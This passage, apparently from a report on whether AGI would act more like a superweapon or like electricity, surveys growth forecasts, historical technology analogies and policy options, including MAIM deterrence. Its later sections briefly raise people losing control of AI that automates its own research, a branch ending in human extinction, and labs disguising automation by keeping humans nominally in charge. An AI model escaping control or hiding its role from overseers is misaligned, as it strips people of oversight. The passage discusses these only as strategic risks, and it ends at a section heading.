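The current supply chain is far from that. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that control a robot's joints, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond. Binder's robots also don't have to be humanoid, so a shortage of humanoid parts would not stop all of them from being built.

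The first country to develop AGI might not build the most robots. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industrially. If they could, a few months' lead in AI models would matter less than the ability to build factories quickly.

A country with 25% of world output would need 4.75 doublings relative to everyone else to reach 90%. If output doubled every year and the rest of the world followed the same path later, the country would need a head start of almost five years. A six-month head start would raise its share to only about 32%, and a two-year one to 57%. But if output doubled every month, a head start of less than five months would be enough. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, though he expects physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI.

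### What if machines cannot do everything?

Many economists think a few tasks that machines do badly would hold back everything else. Imagine an economy in which AI makes 90% of tasks free and the other 10% do not improve at all. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is 0.5, output compared with today is

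1 / (0.9/x + 0.1)

where x is how many times more of the automated tasks the economy can do. As x becomes infinite, the first term disappears and output reaches 1/0.1, or ten times its starting level. By the same formula, making half of all tasks free only doubles output, while making 99% of them free multiplies it by 100. Most of the gains therefore come from automating the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around these "weak links". If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. They also model an extreme case in which the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth explodes in that case, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone.

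Their estimates are preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, to find out which tasks firms automated in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their main idea does not depend on it. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after automation removes the vast majority of weak links.

Binder reasonably replies that if humans had to keep doing one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. The tenfold limit above assumes that nobody moves. If everyone freed from the automated 90% could do the remaining tasks equally well, the same formula would allow output to rise 100-fold. Many would need years of training first, and some could never do the work, so the real limit is probably between tenfold and 100-fold.

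One state could still become dominant even if growth has a limit. If only the United States got the tenfold gain, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 77%. But its growth would then slow, and other countries could catch up by automating the same tasks. If weak links persist, the leader's advantage would probably be large but temporary.

Binder and the weak-links economists also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. If people then spent most of their money on services that only humans provided, GDP might grow slowly while the number of machines doubled every year. Weak links in teaching or childcare would do little to stop a country from building drones.

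### What do economists expect?

Many forecasts assume that AI will fall well short of AGI. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, accepts that AI able to do every human task would cause explosive growth, but analyzes only narrower systems.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add a total of about 1% to US GDP over ten years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives his range as 0.93% to 1.16%, or 1.40% to 1.56% with a large investment boom. Binder objects that this kind of estimate in effect treats AI's abilities as fixed at their 2023 level.

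*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's method but accounts for improving models. In its experiments, each year of progress in leading models cut the time people needed for professional tasks by 8%. Extending this trend over ten years gives a productivity gain of about 20%, or 1.8% a year. This is many times Acemoglu's figure but far below explosive growth. The estimate assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays the same.

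The more radical growth forecasts assume that AI could replace human labour in general. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to such forecasts, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50%, even if such AI exists.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median economist expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots that can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year by 2050.

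The economists' reasons included slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey. Some also pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth.

The economists' 80% range for annual growth under rapid AI progress was 1% to 7%, which is wide but falls short of explosive growth. If one country grew at 7% and the rest of the world at 3%, the leader would take about 82 years to go from 25% of world output to 90%. The survey closed in February 2026, before that year's later models were released. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how quickly it would arrive, so better models alone may not settle the argument.

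### Could rivals trade, copy, tax or attack their way out?

Rivals could trade with each other. Countries that trade extensively grow together, so under Davidson's accelerating formula the 75% of the world economy outside the United States would outgrow the American economy. The leader would need more than half of world output before it could cut the others off without being outgrown. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share, since Britain increased its own roughly eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold increase in America's ratio to the rest of the world would give it about 73% of world output, though Britain's lead was not permanent.

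The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could form such a bloc now. But they would have to trust each other. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

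Cutting off trade would also be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to recreate much of what ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that output might fall everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half, and with output doubling every year or faster, it might recover quickly.

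He thinks the strongest objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones by adopting existing technology, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) observes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. A country leading in AI would have to prevent such copying, but its companies would want to sell their products abroad.

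Davidson gives the example of American AI systems teaching German workers how to build robots in German factories. Both countries would gain, but the robots and much of the know-how would end up in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and Chinese companies might then make the sales instead. He concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A bloc of democracies might make that effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group might make it after seizing power.

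A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that spies and engineers copy at human speed. If AI were making years of progress every month, stolen designs might be out of date before a rival could use them. This is a good point about research, but physical products still take time to build, and if the leader sold its robots abroad, buyers could use them to make more robots.

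Sytsma simulated 4,000 versions of a competition between two blocs to test whether leads persist. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew his assumptions evenly from very wide ranges. One assumption ranged from a technology gap that shrank at 30% a year to one that widened by itself at 50% a year. About five in eight runs would therefore start with a gap that widened by itself, which is how he represents an intelligence explosion. These runs made up 96% of those that reached a 100-fold gap.

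He also simulated the follower restricting the leader's access to chips and hardware growth, to slow it down once it was five times richer. Medium-strength policies prevented a 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. The two-thirds figure comes from fewer than 100 cases. The results assume that a country with a fifth of the leader's income could carry out these policies.

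Rival states might be able to tax some of the gains from the leader's AI. In the German example, the factories would be in Germany, so its government could tax their profits. If several AI companies were competing, the factory owners would also keep much of the gain. But a single company with the only good AI could charge far more, and a government that taxed it heavily might lose access to the AI.

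Rivals could also attack. Robot factories, mines and power stations are large and easy to find, and Binder expects the economy's first doubling to take several years. A rival would therefore have more time to notice and respond than in a race decided inside a data centre. It could sabotage the factories, as MAIM proposes for AI projects, or block exports of raw materials. The LessWrong commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

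A leader that survived all this might still lose its advantage when its growth reached physical limits and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt.

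### How fast does wealth become military power?

Binder thinks a lead in automated industry would quickly become a military one. Factories that needed no workers could make huge numbers of shells and drones, and the army would need fewer soldiers to use them. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start could produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. A small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a much larger one without it.

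A country would still have to choose between weapons and growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. A country that spent the other half on weapons would have a stronger army at first, but a rival that reinvested nearly everything could soon have more factories. The leader would gain most by delaying its military build-up, although that would give its rivals more time to respond.

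Four times a rival's output would probably not be enough if the rival had nuclear weapons, since Russia can already deter a far richer United States. With 100 times a rival's output, a leader could afford interceptors that cost ten times as much as the missiles they stopped, so economic growth alone might eventually weaken nuclear deterrence. Sytsma says that whether economic dominance led to military or political dominance would depend on institutions, deterrence and the choices states make.

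Automation might also remove political limits on how a government uses its wealth. Binder points out that citizens have had some influence over governments because governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its income from machines could ignore public opposition more easily, as some oil-rich governments already do. It might then find it easier to spend most of the country's output on weapons, or to block the foreign sales that would let other countries catch up.

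## Which past technologies fall between the atomic bomb and electricity?

Binder expects automated factories to turn an industrial lead into a military one. Britain did something similar in the First Opium War (1839–1842), when steam-powered warships, a product of its industrial revolution, helped it defeat China. Several other technologies have combined features of the bomb and of electricity. For each, we can ask whether the first country to have it gained an advantage and for how long, who built it, whether it spread, and whether anyone managed to restrain it.

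In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan drew lessons from how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. According to Hatz, they emphasised preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful uses, reducing catastrophic risks and managing commercial interests. Although they concluded that technologies such as autonomous robots could rival nuclear weapons in their effect on war (Simonite, 2017), three of the four fields they studied were not nuclear.

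### Steam gunboats in China

British mines and mills had used steam engines for decades before the Opium War. The shipbuilder John Laird built the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer, for the East India Company, and it reached China in late 1840. It could move against the wind and in shallow rivers, so the British used it to attack forts and tow sailing warships into position. In 1842 a British fleet with steamers went up the Yangtze to Nanjing. The Chinese government made peace, opened five ports to British trade and gave up Hong Kong island.

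This case supports the idea that a general-purpose technology can bring sudden military dominance, but only over a country without industry. Britain gained much less over France and the United States, which had steam warships too. Even in China, gunboats did not always win. In 1859 Chinese gunners at the Dagu forts, which guarded the route to Beijing, sank several of them, and the British and French had to come back the next year with a large army.

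Steam warships spread, but some countries used them much better than others. American steamers helped push Japan into opening its ports in 1854. Forty years later Japan's navy defeated China's, although China had two German-built battleships larger than any Japanese ship in the war. That result fits Ding's view that using a technology well matters more than having the best version of it.

Britain's political gains lasted much longer than its military lead, since it kept Hong Kong until 1997. A state with a brief lead in AI might also hope to impose lasting terms on a rival. But China, which had no way to strike London in 1842, now has nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders still cite the Opium Wars as proof that a technologically backward country gets beaten, which gives them a reason to fear falling behind in AI.

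### The Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, had ten large guns when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. It made every existing battleship look out of date. Britain had more of these older ships than any other country, so it lost the most. Germany's first ships of the new type entered service in late 1909, about three years after the *Dreadnought*.

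Britain had a good reason to build HMS Dreadnought anyway. The US Congress had approved two similar ships in 1905, and if the change was coming, Britain preferred to go first. It kept building faster than Germany and still had more dreadnoughts when war broke out in 1914. Britain's lasting advantage came from its shipyards and its budget rather than the first ship. Similarly, a new method that made today's AI models obsolete would wipe out a lead in models, but a country with more data centres could probably rebuild that lead unless the method needed far less computing.

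Governments eventually restrained battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, and the limits held until Japan abandoned them in the 1930s. Battleships were few, huge and slow to build, so they were fairly easy to count. Inspectors would learn much less from counting data centres, because the same building could train a chess program or a cyberweapon.

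### Aircraft and space launch

The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, in the United States, but the country gained almost no military advantage from it. Most American pilots in the First World War flew French or British designs. Aircraft spread quickly because private inventors and companies built them, and early ones were cheap enough to copy.

In 1899, when aircraft meant balloons, the great powers signed a treaty at The Hague against their military use, and they let it expire after five years. Allen told Simonite that some technologies are "so powerful as to be irresistible" and that armed forces had reached the same conclusion about AI. The Hague treaty is weak evidence for this claim, because it lapsed when aeroplanes had barely flown, so governments were keeping an option open rather than giving in to a proven weapon. They later agreed on the Chicago Convention.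 Although it did not stop bombing, Dumbacher includes it among successful controls because it helps to separate civilian from military aviation.

Rockets brought prestige to the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket from its missile programme. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. Hatz cites Barnhart's work on how prestige drove the space race, which may have parallels in the US-Chinese rivalry over AI. A country that announced AGI first might gain status at once and little else for some time. But Sputnik also gave other governments solid evidence of what Soviet rockets could do, because anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite and its rocket was powerful enough to carry a warhead across the world.

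Military use of space was also easier to restrict than military use of the air. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower needed because each had missiles on the ground, but it did not ban spy satellites.

### Cyberweapons and Dumbacher's argument

Cyberweapons are the closest of these cases to AI, since both are software. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. It also spread to computers elsewhere, and in 2010 security researchers found it and began publishing how it worked. An attacker who uses such a weapon therefore risks teaching others to copy it or defend against it.

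Dumbacher thinks AGI belongs with cyberweapons in a class she calls non-kinetic. These technologies handle information and have military effects only through hardware or infrastructure, such as a pipeline or a fighter jet. She finds that governments have signed treaties on kinetic technologies like chemical weapons and nuclear fission but have mostly settled for informal arrangements on non-kinetic ones. United Nations experts have recommended confidence-building measures and non-binding limits on cyberattacks. No international agreement restricts process automation, which armed forces have used since the Second World War. She expects governments to treat AGI like these other non-kinetic technologies.

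Her record of past failures is useful, but the distinction between kinetic and non-kinetic technologies does not explain those failures very well. She classes autonomous weapons as kinetic, yet the only control she lists for them is a political declaration. Radio is non-kinetic, and the International Telecommunication Union's rules on who uses which frequencies bind its members. Countries probably agreed to those rules because interference hurts every radio user. If so, the prospects for controlling AGI depend on whether each state would gain from the others' restraint and whether it could detect cheating.

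Dumbacher also argues that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if its applications were transparent and integrated into military capabilities. This is true of a new missile or drone, but it is less convincing for an attack on a power grid that the victim has already connected to a network.

### What makes a technology strategic?

So far the comparison has been between things that are more or less like weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask a different question: which technologies need attention from the highest levels of government? Their answer is a formula:

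strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is a technology's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that a firm or military service does not consider when making a decision, which leads it to invest too little or take too much risk unless the state steps in. Nationalisation is the extent to which those benefits or costs fall on one country rather than on its rivals as well, and does not refer to state ownership here.

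Because the three factors multiply, a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them. Basic medical research has large externalities, but these benefit rivals too. Even nuclear weapons, which can be decisive, may score too low to be strategic in this sense, because governments already give them all the attention they need.

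Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, including a cumulative kind in which early leaders build up advantages that keep others out. China's defence firms still trailed the leading makers of aircraft engines despite government support, because research was expensive and experience mattered a lot. Rivals also struggle to copy stealth fighters because much of the knowledge lies in how whole organisations work, so stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers would not transfer it. Similarly, stealing an AI model's weights would not give a thief the skill to train the next model.

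The benefits of an infrastructure technology spread to people who did not pay for it. Railways benefited American industry in this way, and radar benefited air defence. Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share its work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected British bombers, but no fighters went up to meet them. Britain quickly built its own radar into a system that could direct a battle.

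The remaining kind is dependency, in which a country relies on a few suppliers for something with no good substitute. In the First World War the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives.

A technology can have more than one of these externalities, and they can conflict. Oil gave British warships more speed and range than coal, but Winston Churchill had to weigh this against relying on imports from distant countries when he considered the switch. Chips have all three externalities, which is one reason chip policy is so difficult.

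Ding and Dafoe thought the infrastructure externality was the most important one for AI. Like Horowitz, they doubted that armed forces could keep a lead in uses that build on civilian research, but they thought leads might last longer in complex weapons with built-in AI. They wrote this before companies were spending billions of dollars on frontier models, and that cost strengthens the case for seeing AI as a cumulative technology. In their terms, AGI is an extreme cumulative technology under the superweapon framing, because AI that improves AI would raise the barrier to entry every month, while under the general-purpose technology framing it is mainly infrastructure.

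Their main historical example is the American panic over Japanese technology in the 1980s. Analysts reported a high-tech trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988, partly because they counted scales and cash registers as high-tech. When others counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, the deficit became a surplus of $3.5 billion. Meanwhile, the armed forces overlooked their reliance on Avtex, a clothing-fibre company that was the only maker of a rayon fibre they needed for missiles and rockets, until it announced in 1988 that it was closing.

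Ding and Dafoe present this history as an illustration, not as proof of their theory. Better labels might not have changed much, since Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine-tool industry anyway. They also warn against subsidising something just because it is called strategic, because governments waste money and back projects that fail.

### The cases compared

| Technology | Advantage for the first mover | How long it lasted | Who built it | Did it spread? | Could governments restrain it? |
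|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam gunboats | Large against China, small against industrial rivals | Decades, with setbacks | Private shipyards and navies | Yes, but few countries used them well | No treaty limited them |
| Dreadnoughts | Small, because Britain's own fleet became obsolete | About three years | Navies and private shipyards | To countries that could afford them | Yes, from 1922 until the 1930s |
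| Aircraft | Almost none for the United States | Gone by the First World War | Inventors and companies | Widely, except the best engines and stealth | Civilian rules, but no lasting ban on bombing |
| Space launch | Mostly prestige | Under four months for the first satellite | Governments, later companies too | Slowly, to a few countries | Yes, for nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Cyberweapons | Useful but hard to measure | Until the victim repairs the flaw | Governments, companies and criminals | Widely | Mostly non-binding rules |

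None of these is a good match for AGI as a whole. Private companies build AI, as they did aircraft, and its developers need large industrial plants, as battleship builders did. Once trained, a model is as easy to copy as a cyberweapon. Being first did not bring lasting domination over an industrial rival in any of the five cases. But none of these technologies could improve itself, so someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reasonably reject them as precedents.

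### Choosing an analogy by its conclusion

Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons for AI. They include an alien, a brain, a slave, a pollutant and a blurry picture of the web. Maas sorts them by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. Both framings in the strategic debate fall under use. Calling AI a "critical strategic asset" like nuclear weapons draws officials' attention to proliferation and races between states, while calling it a "generally enabling technology" like electricity draws their attention to industry, jobs and inequality.

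Word choice can have practical effects. Maas says that the US military's habit of describing the internet as a "space", another domain of war like land or sea, helped create US Cyber Command. He also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", though most people in the virus group still preferred law and order.

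Maas thinks a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is fair for a metaphor alone, but strategists also use analogies to make predictions, and those can be wrong. For example, a strategist who compares AGI to the bomb might predict that a lead will last for years.

Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, states the assumptions behind such comparisons. He thinks international controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses little risk, light rules like the internet's might be enough. If it is both dangerous and easy to get, genetic engineering might be the better model, and governments should be wary of copying their approach to encryption. Anyone who picks the nuclear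 model therefore assumes that AI is dangerous, expensive and possible to monitor, so the comparison cannot be evidence for any of those claims.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the race between AI companies to the illegal drug trade around 1960, and the AI race between the superpowers to the nuclear arms race of the same years. The nuclear parallel again leads him to recommend arms control. The paper also describes how American insurers and retailers began requiring private safety certificates for products in the 1890s. Someone who started from that precedent would probably recommend domestic industry standards.

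A single case can also support opposite policies. Supporters of a US race for AGI can say that Britain was right to build the *Dreadnought* before its rivals did. Opponents can say that Britain gave up its lead and started a more expensive contest. Both accounts are accurate, so the disagreement depends on whether a rival would build AGI anyway, and how soon.

The choice of precedent should depend on which property matters. Technologies that rivals can steal in working form, such as cyberweapons, are more useful than stealth fighters for estimating how long a lead in AGI would last. The useful cases for judging whether a treaty could work are those in which inspectors had something to count and each side gained from the other's restraint. These questions might lead to different precedents, and the answers may not all favour the same framing.

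## What does each framing tell a government to do?

A government has to decide now, before strategists agree on a precedent, who builds frontier models, how open research should be, which foreign scientists to admit, how to divide spending between better models and wider use, and how to respond to a rival's programme. People who share a framing often disagree about these policies, sometimes completely, even though each framing seems to give simple answers.

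### Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics

Webster's three camps show how expectations about AI shape government spending. In August 2025 Webster counted Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, among the sprinters, along with part of the American national security community. If they are right that AGI is close and that whoever has it first will stay ahead, he thinks the United States should build giant data centres and power plants as fast as it can, hoard advanced chips, and hold back Chinese work on AGI. It would also have to neglect other long-term defence projects, perhaps scrapping its next fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If AGI then failed to appear, China might end up ahead in industry and technology.

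Webster thinks most experts in both countries are marathoners, who care more about running models than training them. A government that took this view would build smaller data centres near users, add solar power and batteries, train more engineers, and recruit talent from partners such as India. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* also rejects the sprint and sets out a national strategy for spreading AI.

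The sceptics would rather buy ships and missiles, and would fund AI only where it has clearly proved useful. Webster puts Narayanan and Kapoor in this camp, although they compare AI to electricity and so would fit better among the marathoners.

Webster recommends the marathon for now, since a country can speed up later if AGI turns out to be close. Advocates of a sprint would answer that there may not be time. If the first country to automate AI research pulls away within months, a country that waits for proof before sprinting will start too late to catch up. Webster's advice therefore depends on a slow intelligence explosion, or at least on early warning of a fast one.

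### Four strategies from two framings

Someone who believes AGI would be a superweapon can recommend a race, joint control with rivals, or deterrence. The first three strategies in the table start from that belief, and the last starts from the general-purpose technology framing.

| Decision | Race to AGI | Joint control | Deterrence through MAIM | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds frontier models | A state project, or firms under tight state security | An international body | Private firms, lightly regulated | Private firms, ideally many of them |
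| Research and model weights | Secret | Shared among members | Closed if terrorists could use them | Mostly open |
| Immigration and training | Visas for elite researchers | Scientists from every member state | Easier visas for AI scientists | Mass training of engineers, plus recruitment abroad |
| Spending | Training better models, ahead of other defence projects | Common research and inspection | Chip factories, drones and tools for sabotage | Getting models into firms and public services |
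| Allies | Share costs and join a chip embargo | Join the body alongside rivals | Help to track chips | Long-term partners for talent and markets |
| A rival's programme | Slow it and outrun it | Inspect it | Sabotage it if it bids for dominance | Compete in using AI |

The general-purpose technology framing does not settle trade policy either. A government could sell AI freely so that other countries build on its products, or it could deny rivals the inputs to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend on both the number of chips a country has for running AI and the quality of its AI, so a rival with few chips would have few artificial workers.

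Britain tried to deny other countries its technology during the first Industrial Revolution. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left for the United States in 1789 anyway, having memorised how the new cotton-spinning machines worked. Chips are much harder to reproduce from memory, which is part of why people still disagree about controlling their export.

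### Should the state build AGI itself?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The case for such a programme is fairly strong if AGI would be a decisive weapon. Companies struggle to keep out foreign intelligence services, and few people would want a chief executive to control a weapon that could defeat China. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will need a government chain of command and a level of security that no start-up can provide. A government that controlled the technology could also promise a rival that it would limit its use or development.

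Hendrycks and colleagues think a state project to build superintelligence would be a mistake. They imagine the government using the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send chips to a guarded compound in the desert. Satellites would easily spot the site. Many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and excluding them would drive talent abroad. China would also have reason to sabotage the project, because an American superintelligence would endanger China whether the Americans controlled it or lost control of it.

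One paper draws the possible outcomes of a US project to build AGI as a tree. The United States dominates China only if China does not stop the project, the Americans stay ahead, they keep control while AI automates its own research, and the result is a superweapon. Other branches end with China dominant, human extinction, or a dangerous escalation between the two countries. The paper does not give probabilities for the branches.

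Much of this argument also applies to private companies. Their largest data centres are just as easy to see and hard to defend, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research. A state project adds an official aim of dominance, which Beijing might find more threatening. But if Beijing believed a company was about to build superintelligence, the fact that the company was private would do little to reassure it.

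### Joint control and the Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was an attempt to share control of a superweapon while only one country had it. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented it in June 1946. An international authority would have controlled nuclear work from uranium mining onwards. Its inspectors could have gone anywhere, and no country could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the controls were working, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

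The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then discuss controls. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and give up their own bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their weapons with no way to check what the Soviets were building. The commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

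A similar plan for AI would be a multinational laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a less popular way of giving one project a monopoly, and say policymakers have shown little interest. It would face the same dispute over who gives up what first, though this might be easier to settle while the United States and China are only months apart, since both have something to trade. The laboratory would also have to protect its models from its own members, since a visiting scientist might copy one.

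Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary pause. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, identifies three dangers: a rival state might gain a superweapon, terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and people might lose control of AI. The paper proposes deterrence against rival states, nonproliferation against terrorists, and a mixture of measures against loss of control. It also calls for competitiveness, because a country that avoids catastrophe can still decline.

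*Superintelligence Strategy* centres on deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which it describes as both the situation the great powers are already in and a policy they should adopt. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data a model learns from or making its chips fail more often, which developers might mistake for ordinary bugs. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

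The paper argues that a country probably could not protect itself. Data centres above ground cannot survive hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends ways to make this standoff safer. Rivals should tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They should also allow inspections, so that no state attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. AI inspectors might eventually examine a rival's code and report whether it broke the rules without revealing anything else. The hope is that the standoff will eventually give way to a slow, internationally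 supervised effort to build superintelligence, with an agreement on sharing the benefits.

For nonproliferation, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes requiring sellers to record where every advanced chip goes and banning the release of weights for models that match an expert virologist. It argues that securing AI companies against the best foreign spies would take years, force out Chinese researchers, and make rivals more nervous, so it recommends security aimed only at stopping terrorists and disloyal insiders.

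A supporter of the general-purpose technology framing could have written the competitiveness chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*. It recommends building chip factories outside Taiwan, giving visas to AI scientists and securing supplies of drone parts. It notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. It even concedes that if superintelligence designed a perfect missile defence, how fast a country could build it might depend on the factories it already had.

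### Would the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM's critics agree that a race to superintelligence could be dangerous but doubt that threats of sabotage would make it safer. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equally clear line, so a country could advance in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

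Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line. They add that vague threats can work too, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. But automated research happens inside a company's computers, so it would be harder to notice than a blackout. A laboratory could also keep a few people nominally in charge and claim that its research was not fully automated.

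AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how poor visibility could lead a state to miss signs that a rival was about to become dominant, or to sabotage harmless work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough to notice, but another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections. That is plausible, but the most dangerous period would come before the inspections started.

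Would the threat stop a determined government? Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, doubt it, because a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Suppose a project costs C, would be worth V if it succeeded, and has a chance p of surviving sabotage. If the only penalty is losing the project, racing pays whenever

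p × V > C

An AGI project with a 10% chance of survival is worth starting if success is worth more than ten times the cost, and anyone who thinks AGI would bring world domination will value it far more highly than that. Nuclear deterrence is stronger because the attacker also suffers retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing country would also have to pay for defences, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify harsher action. The added penalty is the risk of a wider war, but the critics doubt that a state would really start one. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

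Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer precedent. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The objection that nobody would bomb a data centre has weakened since March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and its targets were not on American soil, so the attack is weaker evidence about whether one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres in peacetime.

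It is also unclear whether sabotage would do enough damage. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state would not need to hit that many, because the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that it could block them for months or years. Blocking them would slow the construction of new data centres, but a rival that already had enough chips to automate its research could carry on.

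### Delaney's odds

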